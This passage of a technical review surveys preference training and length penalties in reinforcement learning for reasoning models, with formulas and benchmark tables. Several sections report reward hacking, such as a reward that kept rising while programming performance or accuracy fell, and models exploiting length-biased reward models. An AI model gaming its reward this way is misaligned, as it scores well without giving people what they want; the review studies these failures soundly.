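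The second remedy was the language reward, the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. A trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 gets 0.9 on an English question. DeepSeek added this to the rest of the reward, so a small lapse lowers the total far less than a wrong answer does. But GRPO's comparison within a group can magnify small differences. If four correct responses include three entirely in English and one that is 90% English, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer.

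DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. The reward kept language use consistent and slightly lowered coding accuracy, while math accuracy stayed about the same. DeepSeek-R1 can still mix languages when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

The table shows how scores changed across the stages. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit.

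| | R1-Zero | R1 after readable demonstrations | After reasoning training | After more fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The low AIME score in the second column doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because R1-Zero had been through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, while the model in that column had only imitated demonstrations. DeepSeek attributes the low score to the small number of demonstrations, and later training recovered the loss. However, the final model still scored lower than R1-Zero on two other tests, with 78.8 against 88.1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 71.5 against 75.8 on graduate-level science questions.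 Some of that gap may be a lasting effect of making the model write like a person, but the two models differed in too many ways to be sure.

### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model

The last stage added preference training. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, all for questions that did not require reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times on a five-point scale, from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with a tie in the middle.

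DeepSeek randomised the order of the answers for each of the four judgements, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The same answer still comes first all four times in about one pair in eight. DeepSeek then averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a score gap above 1. If a slight preference counts as 1 point and a significant one as 2, a pair with four slight preferences for the same answer averages exactly 1, so DeepSeek would discard it. This filter removes many unreliable labels, but also close cases that might have taught the reward model finer distinctions.

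DeepSeek balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers only across the whole dataset, so the chosen answer in any given pair could still be much longer or shorter than the rejected one. A reward model could therefore learn to favour long answers to some kinds of question and short answers to others.

In the last stage, which ran for 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training against the reward model risked reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving people what they want. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

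The length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points in this stage, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gain. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 also shared first place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, with style control applied. The stage also included more training on mathematics and code, so preference training may not have caused the rise in the Codeforces rating.

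### Scoring only the final answer

DeepSeek scored only the final answer for helpfulness, to focus on its usefulness to the user and interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A reward model that scored the reasoning trace might penalise false starts and corrections that help the model reach a good answer. It might also reward a trace for looking careful.

This choice leaves the length of the trace uncontrolled, but training still changes the trace because GRPO gives it the same advantage as the final answer. When an answer scores well, the whole trace before it becomes more likely, including any detours. If longer traces tend to lead to better answers, traces will get longer.

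DeepSeek's language and safety rewards covered the reasoning trace, but neither measured its length. In evaluation, DeepSeek gave the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard judges only the final answers, to limit length bias, so a gain on those benchmarks could have come with traces of any length.

Long traces also cause trouble for methods such as DPO. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) attributes this to the randomness of the traces, which makes model updates noisy. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so an independent random error of about 0.05 per token would add up to about 0.9 for a 300-token answer but 5 for a 10,000-token trace. An error that large could swamp the difference between a good answer and a bad one. The paper's method, BVPO, accepts some bias to reduce the noise, and it improved alignment while preserving or improving performance in mathematics.

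### Preference training first: Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put preference training at the start of reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek added it at the end. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, its 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models went through RLHF, then separate stages of reinforcement learning for instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. One 8-billion-parameter version can answer with or without a reasoning trace.

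The reward model had 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs. In some pairs, the chosen answer came from a weaker model, and the rejected one was a stronger model's answer to a slightly different question. These pairs should make it harder for the reward model to succeed by recognising the stronger model's style.

As with DeepSeek-R1, the reward model scored only the final answer, but the training also discouraged traces that used up the 12,000-token response limit. If a response hit that limit before its trace ended, the reward model received the whole unfinished text and usually gave it a low score. Traces of 2,000 and 9,000 tokens could still earn the same reward.

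The researchers left mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF prompts because they trusted program-based checkers more than the reward model on those subjects. In an early experiment that included mathematics, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2%. RLHF improved reasoning even without these prompts. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model that always writes a reasoning trace. LiveCodeBench consists of competitive programming problems.

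| | After demonstrations | After RLHF | After instruction training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 71.4 |

Wang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to less verbose and repetitive output. Before reinforcement learning, their small and medium-sized models left 15–20% of AIME responses unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. A model that stops repeating itself is more likely to reach an answer within that limit. On LiveCodeBench, RLHF sharply reduced reasoning tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model with both modes, and accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems.

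Instruction training cut reasoning tokens by about another 20%, but this time accuracy slipped by half a point. The mathematics and programming stages then made traces longer again and raised accuracy on medium and hard problems. RLHF seems to have removed mostly unnecessary reasoning, while these later stages added reasoning that the harder problems needed.

The drop on IFEval shows a conflict between two kinds of preference. If a user asks for at most 100 words, a reward model may prefer a thorough answer of 150 words, but IFEval counts it as a failure. The researchers mention this kind of conflict, although they mainly blame the similarity between their RLHF prompts and IFEval's. Training on the rules alone creates the opposite problem, since a badly written summary can earn full marks for staying under 300 words. For the models that always reason, the researchers combined the two signals:

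reward = 1 + sigmoid(preference score) if the answer follows the instructions, and 0 if it does not.

The preference scores were first rescaled within each group, as rewards are in GRPO. A compliant answer one standard deviation above the group's average earns 1.73, and one equally far below earns 1.27. An answer that breaks the instructions cannot outscore one that follows them, even if it is better written. IFEval scores recovered to well above their starting point, but ArenaHard scores fell by 3 to 4 points.

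The reward model's size also mattered. In a separate experiment on an older 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making outputs longer. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, lengths stayed much more stable and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3% higher, so a length-biased reward model can hurt accuracy as well as make answers wordy.

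The researchers also penalized these models for mixing languages. In mathematics, they gave any response that mixed languages a reward of −1. The same penalty hurt performance in programming, so there they used 0, the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains the problem. If three of four responses are wrong and the fourth gets −1 for mixing languages, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.58, and training makes wrong answers more likely. If the fourth gets 0 instead, all four advantages are zero. DeepSeek's language reward also lowered performance in coding but not in mathematics, and it may have had a similar side effect.

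### Nemotron-Cascade 2 reverses the order

The researchers who built the first Nemotron-Cascade got much worse results when they put instruction training before RLHF. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still adopted that order for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They argue that the best order depends on the model's behaviour, which had changed with better demonstrations and harder training tasks.

The reward model had also changed to a generative one, which writes out a comparison of two responses before scoring them. With this model, RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following, but instruction training could still lower ArenaHard scores. Running RLHF later therefore let it reverse those losses. Accuracy on IFBench, a test similar to IFEval, was 83.1% after instruction training and 82.9% in the final model.

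RLHF lasted about 30 steps, compared with about 800 for the first version. The model generated 16 responses per prompt, and the reward model compared all 120 pairs. The reward also included a length adjustment and a bonus for concise answers of good quality, both taken from an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano.

RLHF was not the only source of preferences. Before that stage, Yang and colleagues had the model learn from three earlier versions of itself, one of them trained with RLHF. The model writes a response, and the relevant teacher supplies a separate advantage for each token:

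token advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(model's probability).

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.3, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.6 and −1.10 when the teacher gives it 0.1. Each token in the trace therefore gets its own feedback, instead of the whole trace sharing one score with the final answer. After 52 steps, the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5, while ordinary RLHF reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The 52 steps don't include training the teacher, which needed RLHF first.

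### Two rounds of preference training in Nanbeige4.2-3B

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, gives the clearest figures on length. After fine-tuning, the model often repeated its reasoning, kept re-examining the same point or failed to stop. The developers trained a reward model to score the overall quality of each response. It gave higher scores to responses that were correct, relevant, well formatted and properly finished, and it penalised repetition.

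They then ran two rounds of RLHF, the first on responses with a trace and the second mainly on responses without one. The table shows results after each round, always with the trace switched on. Bad cases are responses that had formatting errors or exceeded the length limit.

| | After demonstrations | After RLHF with traces | After RLHF mainly without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents)** | | | |
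| Accuracy | 50.00% | 53.00% | 57.00% |
| Bad cases | 17.00% | 8.00% | 2.00% |
| Average tokens | 19,545 | 13,791 | 7,915 |
| **LiveCodeBench v6** | | | |
| Accuracy | 65.45% | 68.51% | 72.10% |
| Bad cases | 6.49% | 0.95% | 0.00% |
| Average tokens | 25,905 | 16,781 | 15,182 |
| **PinchBench v2 (tasks for AI agents)** | | | |
| Accuracy | 55.89% | 71.14% | 75.49% |
| Bad cases | 5.44% | 8.16% | 2.72% |
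| Average tokens | 20,515 | 13,098 | 11,808 |

Across the two rounds, average length fell by 60% on AA-LCR, 41% on LiveCodeBench and 42% on PinchBench, while accuracy rose on all three. The developers argue that many failures came from loops and malformed output rather than faulty reasoning.

The LiveCodeBench figures are consistent with this. If bad cases count as wrong, about 70% of the remaining responses were right after fine-tuning. If all the bad cases were repaired and were right at the same rate, accuracy would rise by about 4.5 points, roughly two thirds of the 6.65-point gain. On AA-LCR, by the same calculation, repairing bad cases would account for the whole gain. On PinchBench, accuracy rose by almost 20 points while bad cases fell by less than 3 points, so the model must have improved in other ways.

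Runaway responses can also distort average length. If 6.5% of responses ran to 100,000 tokens and the rest averaged 15,000, the overall average would be about 20,500. Part of the reduction may therefore come from having fewer runaway responses, and the typical response may have shortened by less than the average did. Median lengths would help to show how much the typical response changed.

The second round's result is more surprising, because training mainly on responses without a trace made responses with a trace shorter. The developers conclude that both modes share the skills of avoiding repetition and stopping at the right point. However, the Nanbeige results do not include a model that spent the second round on responses with a trace, so some of the further shortening may come from more training. When Wang and colleagues split RLHF evenly between the two modes, their model similarly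 did better on tests with a trace than one whose RLHF used only responses with a trace. Yang and colleagues also saw slight gains from mixing the modes, but instruction following got so much worse that they trained only with traces.

### Comparing the designs

| | What the quality reward scored | When preference training ran | Reasoning accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Final answer | Last 400 steps of the final stage | AIME 2024: 78.1 → 79.8 across the whole stage | Not among the stage-by-stage results |
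| Nemotron-Cascade (8B) | Final answer, or the whole response if the trace was unfinished | Straight after demonstrations | LiveCodeBench v6: 56.7 → 67.3 | Far fewer reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Responses compared in pairs | After instruction training and learning from teachers | Maintained, according to the developers | Reward favoured shorter responses |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | Overall response | Straight after demonstrations | LiveCodeBench v6: 65.5 → 72.1 | 41% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench |

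The two models that had preference training right after training on demonstrations became both shorter and more accurate. Both were verbose at first and often failed to finish, so they had a lot of unnecessary text to cut. DeepSeek-R1 had already had a long stage of reasoning training, and too much preference training made it worse at programming. Timing may explain the difference, but the reward models and training prompts also differed. No developer has run the same preference stage early and late on one model while keeping everything else the same.

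Nemotron-Cascade's reasoning traces got shorter even though its training scored only the final answer. Its token limit and the low scores for unfinished responses probably helped. The total token counts for Nanbeige4.2-3B do not separate savings in the trace from savings in the answer.

Preference training does not reliably shorten responses either. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small model trained with both RLHF and checkable problems, whose traces and final answers grew considerably longer during training. To shorten them, the developers strengthened separate penalties for the trace and the answer and stopped excluding over-long responses from the rest of the training. Alternately tightening and loosening these controls improved accuracy while still keeping responses shorter.

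## Length penalties on problems with checkable answers, 2025–2026

Because checkers score only correctness, developers who want shorter reasoning traces have mostly added a length penalty to the reward. A badly chosen penalty can lead the model to skip reasoning it needs, and GRPO's advantage calculation can make a mild penalty act like a severe one.

### Why traces grow

Traces can grow simply because longer attempts succeed more often. Suppose a model writes eight long and eight short responses to a problem, and five of the long ones and three of the short ones are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the long responses have an average advantage of +0.25 and the short ones −0.25. Training then makes long responses more likely, even though the reward does not depend on length.

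This effect depends on the problems. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Its responses became much shorter on a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, but grew when the researchers added competition mathematics, which needs more reasoning.

The training loss may also favour long wrong answers. The usual argument runs as follows:

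1. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, for example −1 if the response is wrong.
2. It then averages over the response's tokens. Each token has a weight of −1/500 in a 500-token response and −1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one.
3. Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong response only a tenth as strongly.
4. For correct responses the sign is positive, so the tokens of short ones get the stronger encouragement.

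On this account, a model that is mostly wrong drifts towards longer responses and a model that is mostly right drifts towards shorter ones.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more per-token terms to sum. In the example, 500 tokens at −1/500 each and 5,000 tokens at −1/5,000 each both total −1. They reach the same conclusion from the token that ends the response. A negative advantage makes that token less likely, so the model tends to keep writing, while a positive advantage makes it more likely. This argument is incomplete too, because a negative advantage also makes all the earlier tokens less likely, and those are the tokens that continued the response.

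For PPO, the older algorithm, they derive an approximate formula for the average loss:

loss ≈ −R / (number of tokens × (1 − λ)).

R is the final reward minus what PPO's value model predicted just before the end of the response. The setting λ, usually 0.95, controls how far the final reward reaches back through the response. At 0.95, its total weight is equivalent to about 20 tokens. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, this matters less in longer responses. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one.

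To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The responses got longer and the loss fell. The falling loss is weak evidence, because the formula gives longer responses a lower loss regardless of why they are longer. The increase in length is stronger evidence, because the reward was the same for every response and so could not have caused it.

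The effect seems to be small in GRPO. Liu and colleagues consider it minor because correct and wrong responses roughly balance. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems averaged 281 tokens before GRPO and 295 after 100 steps, while correct answers stayed at 212. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports two training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model without averaging over tokens or dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in these runs, compared with 52.6% with standard GRPO.

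The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the old and new models' probabilities for whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO excludes responses whose probability has changed too much, and in practice it excludes more wrong responses than right ones. The remaining responses are mostly correct, so the loss favours short ones. Liu and colleagues cancelled the bias by multiplying each response's loss by its length. Responses became longer and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by up to 6.9% over GSPO, so an unbiased loss does not necessarily produce short responses.

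### Kimi k1.5's comparison within a group

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the first widely used penalties in January 2025, with its model Kimi k1.5. It ranks each response between the shortest and longest in its group:

position = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

The shortest response gets a length score of 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. A correct response receives its score as its length term. A wrong response receives its score only if the score is negative, and otherwise gets 0, so it earns no bonus for being short. The developer multiplies the length term by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

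The table shows an example of this with two correct and two wrong responses and a weight of 1. The last column gives the advantages GRPO would compute from the totals.

| Response | Tokens | Correctness | Length term | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2,000 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.52 |
| Correct, long | 6,000 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.17 |
| Wrong, short | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |
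| Wrong, long | 6,000 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.18 |

Without the length term, the advantages would be +1 for both correct responses and −1 for both wrong ones. With it, training still reinforces the long correct response, but only slightly. At a weight above 2, the long correct response would score below the short wrong one. The term also doesn't depend on the size of the length gap, so if the long responses had 2,010 tokens instead of 6,000, every number in the last four columns would be the same.

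*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this penalty with several others on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The penalty did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens per response. With a limit of 32,000, it hurt accuracy, whereas under a gentler method accuracy fell at first and then recovered. Testing at only one token limit can therefore make an aggressive penalty look better or worse than it is.

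### DAPO's penalty near the length limit

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalises only responses that approach the maximum length. In its experiments the maximum was 20,480 tokens, and the first 16,384 were free:

penalty = −(tokens beyond 16,384) / 4,096, down to a minimum of −1.

DAPO subtracts nothing from the reward for a response of 500 or 16,000 tokens, and 0.5 for one of 18,432 tokens. It gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct response at the length limit scores 0, still above any wrong response.

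The purpose was to make training more stable. Training systems cut off responses that reach the length limit and commonly score them as failures, even if the reasoning was sound. The developers first excluded these responses from training, which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Later adding the gradual penalty raised it from 38% to 41%. They also averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of within each response, so that gibberish and repetition in long responses would count fully. This added only one percentage point, but they found that length then grew more healthily.

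### Penalties on correct responses only

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give wrong responses 0 and reduce the reward of correct ones according to their length:

reward for a correct response = 1 − α × sigmoid((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from only the correct responses to the same problem, so a 6,000-token solution to a hard problem loses little if other correct solutions are just as long. If the only two correct responses have 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, they are one standard deviation below and above the mean, and with an α of 0.2 their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85. A correct response always scores above a wrong one because the sigmoid stays below 1 and α is less than 1.

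After 100 steps of training, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy. On MATH it used 30% fewer, and accuracy fell by about one point. On AIME 2024 it used 16% fewer and was slightly more accurate. The reductions were largest on the easiest problems, where the model had the most unnecessary reasoning to cut. Developers can train several models with different values of α and choose among them.

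Leaving wrong responses unpenalised for length also avoids a problem when every response in a group is wrong. Ordinarily, all the advantages in such a group would be zero. If wrong responses also lose reward for length, the shortest one gets a positive advantage, which trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. Under the standard formula, this pressure continues however small the length differences become, because a group of two responses with unequal rewards always gets advantages of +1 and −1. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues that the advantages grow without limit as the responses approach the same length, but that cannot be right for the standard formula.

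Excluding wrong responses from training is much worse than giving them a reward of 0. Wu and colleagues tried excluding them, with a reward of 1 for correct responses under 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. This left only the contrast between short and long correct responses, so the model learned to favor short responses, and after about 400 steps it stopped reasoning.

### How dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size

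A developer might choose a very small penalty to be safe. In GRPO this does not work when every response in a group is correct. Suppose each response earns

reward = 1 − γ × length,

where γ is the price per token. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1:

reward − mean reward = −γ × (length − mean length).

The rewards differ only through γ × length, so their standard deviation is γ times that of the lengths. Dividing one by the other gives

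advantage = −(length − mean length) / standard deviation of the lengths.

γ no longer appears. *APR* (2026) gives a version of this derivation for its own penalty. The table shows the effect on four responses when the penalty applies only to correct ones.

| | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, γ = 0.0001 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
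| All correct, γ = 0.000001 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Longest one wrong, γ = 0.0001 | +0.85 | +0.57 | +0.28 | −1.70 |
| Longest one wrong, γ = 0.000001 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Cutting γ to a hundredth of its size almost removes the penalty if one response in the group is wrong, but changes nothing if all are correct. In an all-correct group, training discourages the longest response more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer in a group that was half right. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator rarely helps. If it is 0.000001, γ would have to fall to about one billionth before the advantages halved.

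Problems that the model always solves are the best place to save tokens, and *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately applies length pressure only to groups in which every response is correct. If shortening starts to cause mistakes, groups become mixed and the reward for correctness takes over again. But a group can be all correct by luck. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight responses right in 43% of groups, and each of those groups pushes the model at full strength towards shorter responses. The developer also can no longer make the penalty milder.

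A similar problem can occur when nearly all the responses in a group are correct. In their work on a method called GR3, Li and colleagues point out that when 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct response of above-average length can get a negative advantage.

One remedy is to drop groups in which every response is correct, as DAPO does for other reasons, but this also discards the groups whose responses are easiest to shorten. Another is to leave out the division. Arora and Zanette only subtract the average reward of the other responses, so α keeps its intended strength.

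### Comparing correct responses with each other

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem in groups that mix correct and wrong responses. Suppose two of four responses are correct, each is 3,000 tokens long, and the penalty γ is 0.0001 per token. Each correct response earns 0.7 and each wrong one earns 0, so the group mean is 0.35. The wrong responses add no length to that mean, so the formula in effect compares 3,000 tokens with 1,500. Each correct response ends up 0.35 above the mean instead of 0.5, although neither is longer than the other. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would bring the advantage back to +1 in this example, so the problem is less serious there than the paper's formula suggests.

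Their method, DDCA, calculates accuracy and length separately:

advantage = accuracy advantage − β × share correct × (length score − average length score of the other correct responses).

The length score is a sigmoid like Arora and Zanette's, and it applies only to correct responses. If two of eight responses are correct, the length term has a quarter of its full strength, which penalizes long solutions to hard problems less. The method does not divide by the standard deviation, so β does not cancel.

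The table compares DDCA with a fixed penalty per token on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The second, DeepScaleR, is a version of the first that had already received more reinforcement learning.

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, original | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Trained without a penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
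| GRPO with a fixed price | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR, original | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| GRPO with a fixed price | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| DDCA | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

The fixed length penalty cut tokens by 75–87% on the easy problems and lowered both models' accuracy there. This is expected when γ cancels, since easy problems produce the most all-correct groups. DDCA avoided the accuracy losses. Peng and colleagues highlight a token saving of about 60% on GSM8K, but that figure applies only to DeepScaleR, and the other model saved 28%.

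### Penalising the least useful steps

The penalties described so far treat every token in a response alike. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAP, a method that aims to make the model cut the parts that contribute least. SWAP divides the reasoning trace into chunks of roughly equal length and measures each chunk's gain, which is how much it increases the likelihood the model assigns to the correct answer. Most chunks had almost no gain, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5.

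SWAP takes the median length of the correct responses in the group as a target. A response over the target has a total penalty of

λ × (length − target) / target,

and SWAP divides this among the steps, with weights proportional to exp(−gain / τ). A response of 6,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 has a penalty of 0.5λ. If it had only two steps, with gains of 0 and 1, and τ were 1, the useless step would bear 73% of the penalty and the useful one 27%. The step rewards affect training only when the final answer is correct.

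In the researchers' tests on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 56.3% shorter, and its average accuracy rose by 4.3 points to 46.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 50% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%, although its accuracy on programming fell slightly.

Some of the improvement probably came from extra training on 40,000 mathematics problems, which the original models did not receive. On the smaller model, SWAP beat the most accurate rival method by 1.6 points, with responses about 40% shorter. The measure of gain may also undervalue some useful steps, such as ruling out a tempting wrong approach, because they might not immediately make the right answer more likely.

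### Penalising text after the first correct answer

Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises this directly. For a response that ends with the right answer,

penalty = tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens.

If the correct answer first appears at token 3,000 of 4,000, the penalty is 0.25. If the model first writes a wrong answer, checks it and corrects it, the checking is not penalized. However, the model cannot reliably distinguish right first answers from wrong ones before checking them, so the penalty will discourage checking most on the kinds of problem where first answers are usually right.

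The researchers first fine-tuned each model on shorter examples and then applied the penalty. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average response fell from 8,295 to 5,918 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. For Qwen3-32B, responses were 40% shorter and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. Training used only mathematics, but responses on science, programming and long documents also became shorter.

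The researchers use a combined score to compare methods that differ in both accuracy and length. For each token limit t, they calculate the share of questions that the model answers correctly in fewer than t tokens. They average this share over all limits from zero to the original model's mean length. If that mean is 8,000 tokens, a correct answer in 2,000 tokens counts for 0.75, and a correct answer in more than 8,000 counts for 0.

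The score rose from 71.6 to 76.6 for Qwen3-8B. However, a score defined this way cannot exceed accuracy, and the original model scored 71.6 with an accuracy of 69.9%, so the published scores must have been calculated differently. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the score fell from 62.1 to 59.7 even though accuracy rose slightly and responses became 26% shorter.

### When a penalty destroys accuracy

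Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report a clear failure of a length penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0.005 per token from the reward for every response, right or wrong. The table shows the model's results on GSM8K.

| | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
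| After 30 steps | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| After 50 steps | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and it rises throughout. At this penalty weight, saving 49 tokens adds 0.245 to the reward, while losing 18 points of accuracy subtracts only 0.183, so training raised the reward even though accuracy fell. The responses were also short to begin with, so the model had little to cut except necessary working. Xie and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline for their own method and report only one penalty weight, so a milder penalty might still work on the same model.

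Other results suggest that the unit of the penalty and the choice of training problems also matter. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) compared a penalty per token with a penalty per paragraph. The per-token penalty gave 66.6% accuracy on GSM8K with 92 tokens, while the per-paragraph penalty gave 89.0% with 344. Wu and colleagues found that training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time made responses collapse and accuracy fall. They attribute the collapse to a shortage of correct responses to learn from. Training only on easier problems was stable and did about as well on AIME 2025 as training on the full set.

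Larger models can lose accuracy too. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a length penalty scored 51.25% on AIME 2025 with 5,599 tokens, while the original model scored 60.0% with 6,595 tokens. Steering the original model towards shorter responses during generation, without retraining it, gave 54.17% at almost the same length as the penalised model.

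Developers may not need a length penalty to shorten responses. Fatemi and colleagues propose a second phase of ordinary reinforcement learning on a few problems that the model can sometimes solve. The model then succeeds often enough for the loss to favour short responses, and they report much shorter traces with equal or better accuracy.

### Whose preference a token count serves

All these penalties use token count as a proxy for cost and waiting time, both of which it tracks closely. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the 5,600 tokens that SWAP saved per response on its smaller model would cost 28 cents.

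Token counts are a much weaker measure of what people like to read. Arora and Zanette's penalty covers the whole response, so a model can lower the penalty by cutting the explanation from its final answer. The more aggressive version of the method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* deliberately trains the model to do this, with fine-tuning examples that keep the result but omit the summary that normally follows the trace. That step alone shortened responses by 10% without reducing accuracy, but the accuracy check uses only the result, and a student might have wanted the summary.

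Some developers instead train models to aim for a trace length the user requests. *ConciseRL* (Dumitru, Peteleaza and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single standard but replaces the token count with a conciseness score from a language model that reads the trace. Such a judge can, in principle, distinguish a repeated check from a necessary step of the same length. On the MATH dataset, the method used up to 31 times fewer tokens on simple problems and up to 3.6 times fewer on the hardest, while accuracy rose by 7% and 7.5% respectively. Stronger judges gave better results. The score is closer than a token count to a reader's idea of conciseness, but it applies to the reasoning trace, which many users never see.

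## Length control when the reward is a quality score, 2025–2026

When a program can check answers, a developer can apply a length penalty to the correct ones, because the shorter of two correct solutions is usually better. There is no such check for a wedding speech or advice about a difficult manager. A reward model might give four drafts scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74, but those scores don't show which drafts are good enough for the developer to start favoring shorter ones.

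Reward models don't score on a fixed scale, so a threshold such as 0.70 may be the score of the best of 16 drafts on one prompt and the worst on another. Telling padding from useful detail is also difficult, as usual. Weng and colleagues point out that good drafts tend to have nearly equal scores, so a length term that looks small can outweigh the difference in quality between them.

### How Nemotron 3 Nano's developers scored its answers

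NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano, an open reasoning model with 31.6 billion parameters, in December 2025. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes preference training with a generative reward model. NVIDIA chose this type because other researchers had found that it generalises better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, so it is harder for the language model to exploit.

They built it from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. It reads the conversation and two candidate answers, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also ranks the two answers against each other on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

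The developers trained the reward model with GRPO on pairs that already had reference scores. Its own reward was

reward = −10 × format error − |error in first score| − |error in second score| − |error in ranking|,

where the format error is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the reference scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the reward model predicts 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, it earns −2. The pairs came from HelpSteer3 (a successor to HelpSteer2), from Chatbot Arena votes, and from synthetic examples about safety. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the reward model could not gain by favouring whichever answer came first.

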